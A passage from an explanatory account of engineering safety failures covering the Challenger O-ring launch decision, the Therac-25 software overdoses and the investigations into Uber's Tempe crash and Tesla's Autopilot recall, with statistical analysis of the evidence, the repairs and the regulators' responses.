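A leak test made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings. Because putty could hide a bad ring, NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which focused jets of hot gas on the rings at ignition. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Mulloy and Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, both told the Commission that they had understood the connection. They accepted more erosion because they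 wanted greater confidence that the primary ring could seal.

### Boisjoly's memo and the slow redesign

The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, with the O-rings at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, inspected the boosters afterwards and found the grease between the rings black with soot over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The one-page version of Thiokol's 18-page analysis that headquarters received did not mention temperature.

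On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He argued that the failed nozzle ring had undermined the case for continuing to fly while engineers worked on a solution. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it was a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and people could die. He asked for a team dedicated to the problem. According to the copy published by the Online Ethics Center, his manager, J. R. Kapp, concurred. Boisjoly did not single out cold weather or ask NASA to stop flying.

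Lund set up a task force three weeks later. Thiokol and Marshall had just told NASA headquarters that the weak backup seal was the most critical problem and that they should stiffen the joint as soon as possible. They said it was safe to fly in the meantime. The Rogers Commission later judged this briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Thiokol soon had 43 possible designs for the field joint, but other departments gave the task force little help. Robert Ebeling, one of the managers involved, opened a progress report in October with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had repaired the joint. He said so to his colleagues on the task force but, as he admitted to the Commission, "not to the right people".

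In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although no repair was ready. When Rogers asked Russell, who had drafted the request, why he had made it, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Russell said Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff entered the problem as closed anyway, five days before the launch. The paperwork certifying Challenger as ready to fly did not mention the O-rings.

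### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a low of about 22°F overnight and 26°F at launch time. Ebeling gathered the seal engineers in Utah. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, arranged a conference call with NASA and asked for a recommendation based on engineering, not programme management. The main session began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time.

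Boisjoly and his colleagues presented the history of damaged rings, their bench tests and the soot from the 53°F flight. They argued that cold would harden the rubber, thicken the grease and delay the primary ring's seal. If that ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

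Someone on the call objected that soot had also passed the rings on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

Mulloy said that NASA had already accepted flying on one effective seal and that nothing in the charts changed that. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words, but meant that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful ones. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "somewhat appalled" by Thiokol's reading of the data but would not launch over the company's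 objection.

The 53°F limit was open to challenge because NASA understood the motor to be qualified down to 40°F. McDonald himself later said he could see why NASA disputed the limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first backed his engineers. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted half an hour. According to the Rogers Commission, McDonald testified that NASA had told Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this.

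During the break, Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot. When neither could persuade the managers, they stopped. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could still seal after losing far more rubber than any field-joint ring had yet lost, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary did not. NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup in 1982.

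Lund told the Commission that he reversed his position because he thought the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, explained that five of the Shuttle's six field joints did not fail the next morning, so an engineer who had "proved" that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them.

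At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Marshall's Shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he had done all he could and that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer. McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in Florida and told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

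Thiokol's managers had overruled the warning, and it never reached the officials above Marshall. Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, late that evening about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter settled at his own level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

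The air was 36°F when Challenger lifted off, and the coldest point of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Less than a second after ignition, cameras recorded puffs of black smoke from that joint. A flame appeared there 58 seconds into the flight and burned into the external fuel tank.

### The flights missing from the comparison

The managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Seven earlier flights had damaged field-joint rings, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and those seven temperatures alone show no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals one, because nearly all of them were warm. The counts below come from the Rogers Commission's list of flights and leave out one warm flight whose boosters sank.

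| Flights compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All flights with recovered boosters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Flights with the 200-pound leak check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{23}{4} = \frac{35}{8855} \approx 0.004$$

or about one in 250. The stronger leak check could explain part of the pattern, because all four cold flights had it. Among the 15 flights that did, the chance is still only about one in 90. These odds exaggerate the case a little, since the dividing line between cold and warm comes from looking at the results.

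Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, in 1989. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some condition. With $p$ as the chance that a given field joint suffers damage and $T$ as its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 5.085 - 0.1156\,T$$

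At 31°F, this gives each joint a damage probability of about 0.82, so roughly five of the six joints should show damage. At 60°F the probability is 0.14, or an average of less than one damaged joint per flight. Most damage was survivable, so the three statisticians also estimated how often it would lead to a catastrophic leak. They estimated at least a 13% chance of losing the Shuttle this way at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

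No Shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the 13% estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. Even the 2% estimate is alarming, because at that rate 24 launches would have a 38% chance of at least one disaster. Most launches were warmer than 60°F and presumably safer, but waiting for warmer weather would have reduced the danger without removing the flaw.

NASA disliked such calculations. "Statistics don't count for anything," its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

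Edward Tufte, an authority on statistical graphics, blamed Thiokol's engineers in *Visual Explanations* (1997) for failing to display evidence they already had. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte's graph used temperatures the engineers did not have that night, mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and combined different kinds of damage when the engineers' argument was about gas blowing past the seal. This is a good defence of the engineers, who had one afternoon to prepare, but a weaker defence of Thiokol and NASA as organisations, which had had a year since the 53°F flight to collect and plot the temperatures.

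### Gradual acceptance or a knowing gamble

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from this case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her conclusions alongside other views. She argued that engineers and managers followed the rules, and rejected the view that managers broke them and gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. In her view, each new sign of damage was analysed in a way that made it seem acceptable. Engineers and managers then compared the next sign with the last one instead of with the original design, in which gas never touched the rings. On the final night, Marshall's managers demanded their usual kind of numerical evidence, and the engineers did not have it.

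Much of the testimony supports her. Marshall's booster office stopped treating erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office received no anomaly reports about it. The engineers had also accepted some damage. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience, and McDonald had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the problem.

The opposing view is that managers understood the danger and gave way to pressure. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to fear losing that customer, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. Mason, however,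 testified that the NASA managers' remarks made little difference to him. The sociologist Charles Perrow later criticised Vaughan for using culture to explain what he thought power explained better. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives blamed years of poor technical decisions more than the communication failures the Commission had stressed.

Vaughan's account explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than it explains the night before launch. Thiokol's engineers had come to accept erosion, but not a launch in such cold, and their company had put a temperature limit in writing. Lund abandoned that limit without any new evidence that the cold was harmless. Even so, the launch was a knowing gamble only if managers believed that the joint was likely to fail, and none of them testified that they did. Hardy also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, which suggests that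 a firm answer from the company would have stopped the flight.

### Columbia

Thiokol redesigned the joint after the accident, adding a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that limited how far the gap could open. The Shuttle flew again in September 1988, and none of its remaining 110 flights suffered a catastrophic booster leak. NASA also created a safety office that reported directly to the agency's head, as the Commission had recommended. But Boisjoly wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately changed how it thought about risk.

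On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank during the launch of the Shuttle Columbia and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and the agency had come to treat the problem as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and NASA kept flying while engineers studied the cause.

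The heat shield was also a known worry. In 1988, NASA's head of mission safety and some astronauts raised concerns about its tiles with the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, as she recalls in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The hazards she went on to study included foam from the tank, although the part that failed on Columbia was a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge, not a tile.

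While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they could not establish who had made them or whether they were mandatory. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, those working on Columbia never gave managers a clear recommendation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that the Columbia engineers had also had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe. Vaughan contributed to the board's work, and the board adopted much of her explanation. It also found that managers had been under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for a stage of the International Space Station.

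The board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The redesigned joint had worked for more than 14 years, but the reforms to decision-making had not stopped NASA from treating another known flaw, foam breaking off the external fuel tank, as routine. NASA then removed the foam from the part of the tank where Columbia's foam had come loose, and later set up a formal procedure for dissent. When the Shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound broke away from a different part of the tank. It missed the spacecraft, but NASA suspended flights for another year.

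## The Therac-25 radiation machine: repairs to a cause that had not been found

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada. Three of the patients died of complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. Investigators of the DC-10, 737 MAX and Challenger accidents soon knew which part had failed, but the maker of the Therac-25 only guessed at the cause of an early accident. It repaired the part it suspected and told hospitals that the machine was now far safer.

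Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and had installed 11 of the machines. The main account of the accidents is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and government files. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information on how AECL developed its software, so they inferred much of it from correspondence and testimony.

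### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable held the equipment for each kind of treatment. In the electron position, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In the X-ray position, the target and filter sat in the path of the strong beam. In a third position, a mirror and a light helped staff line up the patient, and no beam was supposed to come on. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it would reach the patient without passing through the target and filter.

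An *interlock* is a device that stops a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL's earlier Therac-20, which it built with the French company CGR, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. The computer only made that machine more convenient to use. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of the even older Therac-6.

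AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion but did not justify the figure.

Operators were used to the machine stopping often. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, and the operator's manual did not explain them. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the case, adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. When the software classed a fault as minor, the machine only paused, and the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing "P" for "proceed". One operator testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose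 was virtually impossible.

### The microswitch repair

The first known overdose was on 3 June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. A woman receiving treatment after breast cancer surgery felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him three days later that it could not. He later estimated that the woman had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

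AECL did not investigate. The patient sued the company in November 1985, but AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had received no report of the accident before March 1986, only "some rather odd questions" from Still.

The second overdose was in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. Each time the operator pressed "P", as usual, the same thing happened, until the machine shut down after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer that November. The autopsy found that the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement.

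AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected a fault in one of the three microswitches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. They wired that fault into a machine and found weaknesses in the design. A single broken connection could make the position signal ambiguous, and the pin that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was well out of place. They redesigned the signal to tolerate the failure of any one switch and added software to track the turntable as it moved.

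These changes were worth making, but the engineers had shown only that a switch failure could mislead the computer, not that one had done so at Hamilton. AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". It still told hospitals that the new system was an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have multiplied the chance of a switch failure by the chance that the other interlocks would fail too. Even if that calculation was right, it covered only part of the danger. Suppose overdoses can come from either switch failures or software errors:

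$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{switch}} + r_{\text{software}}$$

If the switches and other causes each account for half of the overdose risk, dividing the risk from the switches by 100,000 cuts the total by only about half. If the switches never caused an overdose, the repair doesn't reduce the risk at all.

While AECL prepared the repair, it told users to check the turntable by eye before each treatment. Its letter to US users did not mention that a patient had been hurt. Hospitals could go back to normal procedures once they had the new switches.

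A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for one in November 1985. The bureau also told AECL that, to comply with Canadian law, the machine had to shut down fully after a dose-rate fault instead of pausing. AECL reduced the number of retries allowed after a pause from five to three and did not fit the independent device.

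In December 1985, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff looked for causes other than the machine, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, it replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL had known about the Hamilton patient since the previous summer. Yakima's physicist later wrote that, because of the claimed safety improvement of five orders of magnitude, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault.

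### How quick editing caused an overdose

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She went back and corrected it, pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient had felt a shock and was getting up to find help. The second burst hit him as he rose, and he died five months later.

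Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL also told him that it knew of no other overdoses. The engineers suggested that an electric shock was the cause, but an independent firm found no electrical problem, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error. The beam struck a second man on the side of the face, and he died three weeks later.

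Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They discovered that the fault depended on typing speed. With practice, Hager could correct the entry quickly enough to produce Malfunction 54 whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured the dose at 25,000 rads.

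The program ran several tasks at once, and they shared data without proper coordination. The failure developed in four steps:

1. The operator entered "x". One task read the entry, selected the settings for a strong X-ray beam and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. That task was supposed to watch for corrections during the eight seconds. But the wait consisted of several shorter waits, and at the end of the first one the program cleared the marker that told it to keep looking.
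3. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. The screen showed the correction, and a different task moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The first task finished without noticing the change. The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared them.

The beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation, so they registered a very low dose. The operator therefore thought that her patient needed more.

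AECL repaired the timing error by keeping the marker in place until all the magnets were set. It also had to correct a related mistake in which the program treated the prescription as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom line, even if the operator had since moved back up to edit.

### The same error in the Therac-20

Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, heard about the Tyler accidents and wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then stopped for months. The students made many mistakes and edited their entries in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses because of the same software error.

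On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. AECL had reused some of that machine's software routines in the Therac-25 but left out the circuits that had made their errors harmless. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, and that years of use in one machine do not make software safe in another.

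### A taped-over key and a slow repair

On 15 April 1986, AECL told users to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap, and hold its electrical contacts open with insulating tape. An operator who made a typing error would then have to reset the machine and reenter the whole prescription. The tape was a more dependable interim remedy than an instruction alone, but it guarded only against the editing error.

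The FDA objected on 2 May that the letter described neither the defect nor its dangers and gave no reason for disabling the key. It declared the machine defective, told AECL to notify its customers again and demanded a corrective action plan.

Until then, the FDA had little control over the Therac-25. To sell it, AECL only had to show that it was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not have to until the law changed in 1990. The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. Once the FDA identified a defect, however, it could require AECL to notify buyers and submit a repair plan for approval.

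Canada's regulator had the legal power to enforce changes but had not yet used it against AECL. Gordon Symonds, the official whose report had led to the demands of November 1985, said those demands were still outstanding when the Tyler accidents changed everyone's priorities.

The FDA used its power of approval to press for better evidence. In July 1986 it asked AECL for a documented test plan. AECL replied in September that no single plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". AECL also claimed that its proposed repairs improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The FDA made AECL drop a proposal to keep the pause for some dose faults, and asked for rigorous tests after every software change. These demands improved the plan, but hospitals continued to use the machine while the two sides exchanged drafts.

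### The counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, an operator at Yakima moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up a patient, then gave the "set" command to return it for treatment. After the console displayed "beam ready", the operator turned on the beam, saw no dose on the display and, when the machine paused, pressed "P" to continue. The patient, who died in April, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

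This failure came from a different error. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went from 255 back to 0 and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes, and the program turned on the full beam with the turntable still in the mirror position.

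If the timing of the command is random, the chance of hitting the bad pass is 1 in 256. A tester who tried it 100 times would probably see nothing wrong:

$$\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{100} \approx 0.68$$

A tester would need about 770 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A simple repair made the program set the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one to it.

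Ed Miller of the FDA thought the same error had probably caused the Hamilton accident, and that AECL's microswitch repair "did not really solve the problem". Leveson and Turner treat that link as speculation. They think a software error is more likely than a switch failure at Hamilton, but say nobody can determine which error caused the first three overdoses. After the second Yakima accident, AECL again told users to check the turntable by eye, a precaution that had ended with the microswitch repair.

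An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident if they had been installed. If he was right, the patient lacked that protection because the changes were still not installed after nine months of preparation and review.

### Independent hardware protection

In February 1987, an FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA and Canada's regulator asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. Hospitals could still use it, with extreme caution, for a patient whose need outweighed the risk. The recommendation was to last until August.

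The hospitals' physicists also pushed for hardware protection. Some had already added safety devices to their own machines, including one in Vancouver that AECL had called redundant. In March, users, regulators and AECL met, reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes.

AECL issued its final plan in July. It corrected both known software errors, but its most important additions were in hardware:

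- A separate circuit would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The original system had needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.
- A sensor on the turntable would show operators its exact position, as the Hamilton consultant had recommended in 1985.
- An interlock would check that the target and filter were in place for X-ray treatment.

The plan also barred the beam from coming on if the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. After any fault in the dose system, the operator would now have to re-enter the whole prescription.

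AECL's own checks remained weak. At the March meeting, its quality assurance manager said the company had tested the changes but had not documented the tests. An FDA reviewer later found that AECL's test data appeared to show that the editing repair did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test. A consultant who inspected the code that spread the beam and selected its energy found no errors in how it ran, but could not establish high confidence in it. AECL decided to add hardware interlocks for both functions.

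Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results. The wider industry was slower to accept that such protections were needed. Three decades later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Reproducing a failure before trusting its repair

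Engineers should be able to reproduce a failure before anyone trusts a repair, because they can then repeat the same steps to check whether the repair has stopped it. Hager's work at Tyler gave AECL such a test, but the company had none for the Hamilton failure. Normal operation after the new switches went in was poor evidence that they had worked, because the unrepaired machine had treated six more patients without incident on the day of the Hamilton overdose.

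A successful test also covers only the failure it reproduces. Repairing the editing error would have left the one-byte counter unchanged, which is why Leveson and Turner warn against treating each software error in turn as the whole problem.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the second Yakima overdose either, but they had better evidence than at Hamilton. The operator had accidentally left a piece of film under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another piece with the turntable in the mirror position, and the two films appeared to match. AECL then found an error in the code that could explain how the beam had come on with the turntable in that position.

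When the evidence is thinner, an organisation can still repair any weakness it finds, as AECL did with the switches. But it should record the cause as unknown and keep the interim precautions in place until it has protection that works whatever the cause. It can also prepare to collect better evidence if another failure occurs. Users asked AECL for a printed record of what the machine had done to help them diagnose faults, but the company said the computer did not have enough memory.

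## Automated driving: Uber's test fleet, Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's school buses

Unlike the Therac-25, automated cars log what their sensors detect and how their software responds. Investigators can therefore often reconstruct a crash in detail, and a company can check how its cars behave after a repair. Two US federal agencies can examine that evidence. The NTSB, which investigated the DC-10 accident at Windsor, looks for causes and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects, oversees recalls and can open an inquiry into whether a repair worked.

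### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the company's executives and lawyers about the safety of its test cars. Gizmodo Australia named two of the recipients as Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Five days after the email, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Miller left Uber that month. The news site The Information published his email in December and, according to Fortune (2018), verified his claims with current and former Uber employees.

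Miller wrote that the test cars had been damaged on almost half the days in February. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as saying that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He blamed both the technology and the backup drivers, whom he considered poorly trained. According to Smart Cities Dive, the drivers had to take control every one to three miles. Miller also listed incidents that he said Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk.

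Uber's own records are milder, listing 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month, not counting the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. But Miller also counted damage caused by poor human driving, which may not appear in a list limited to autonomous mode. Nobody can reconcile the two counts without knowing which incidents he included.

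His email, unlike Dan Applegate's memo about the DC-10, reached people with the power to halt the tests, but that doesn't make it an overruled warning. Five days is a short time to act on a long list of complaints, and the crash alone does not show that the executives had considered the email and rejected it.

### The last 5.6 seconds at Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. On the night of 18 March, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph when it detected her, about 350 feet ahead and 5.6 seconds before impact.

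The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

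The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would make the cars brake violently. The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

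Removing the delay would not have helped much by itself. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the same maximum but the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph if she was still in the way. The car could have stopped in time only if the software had predicted her path sooner.

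The car, a Volvo, also had its manufacturer's emergency braking, but Uber's system switched that off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

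That left the operator in the driver's seat as the only safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. After fitting a tablet that made it easier to record events, it combined their jobs, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras facing the operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban in less than a year and dismissed nine of them.

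The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. It knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained operators to watch for them. Operators told investigators they met such pedestrians routinely. Uber relied on its operators to cover a known gap in the software but did little to check that they were paying attention.

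Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Before resuming in December 2018, it changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Its own software now kept an object's history when the classification changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even if that could only reduce the impact of a collision. Uber put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing.

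In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Like AECL's test for the Therac-25's editing error, the simulation covered a failure that the engineers already understood. Uber had limited its new road tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so they could add little evidence about driving at 45 mph. The NTSB judged that the changes in oversight only began to address the problem.

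### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. It conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's findings about driver monitoring, Electrek (2024) reported, but agreed to add warnings and alerts.

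In a recall, the manufacturer files a report describing the defect and the remedy, notifies owners and tells NHTSA each quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. When the remedy is software, the manufacturer can send it to the cars wirelessly, without bringing them into a garage. A company that has no full repair yet can start with an interim remedy. When Waymo recalled its driverless taxis in 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it first restricted where they could go in bad weather, and NHTSA (2026) told it to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

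A software fix can reach nearly every vehicle. Tesla had updated 2,002,587 cars, 98.6% of those recalled, when it filed NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) in July. McDonnell Douglas did not have this direct control over changes to the DC-10's cargo doors, because it relied on airlines to make them. But Tesla's figure covers only installations, and drivers who receive the new warnings can still look away.

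NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy. Tesla made the warnings larger on two models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and as they approached traffic signals and signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week.

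The fifth part dealt with drivers who turned the steering wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Tesla added a setting that cancelled both functions at once and made the car slow noticeably. But on cars already on the road, the setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and a driver could switch it off again while driving.

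Most of this remedy ranks near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, because it depends on drivers noticing and obeying. One of the listed problems was that drivers could use Autopilot away from highways. Tesla still allowed this but required drivers to pay more attention there.

### How NHTSA tests a remedy

A recall often ends an investigation. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into power steering failures on about 376,000 Teslas because of an earlier software recall (Reuters, *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs*). In April 2024, it also closed the Autopilot investigation because of a recall, but at the same time opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate.

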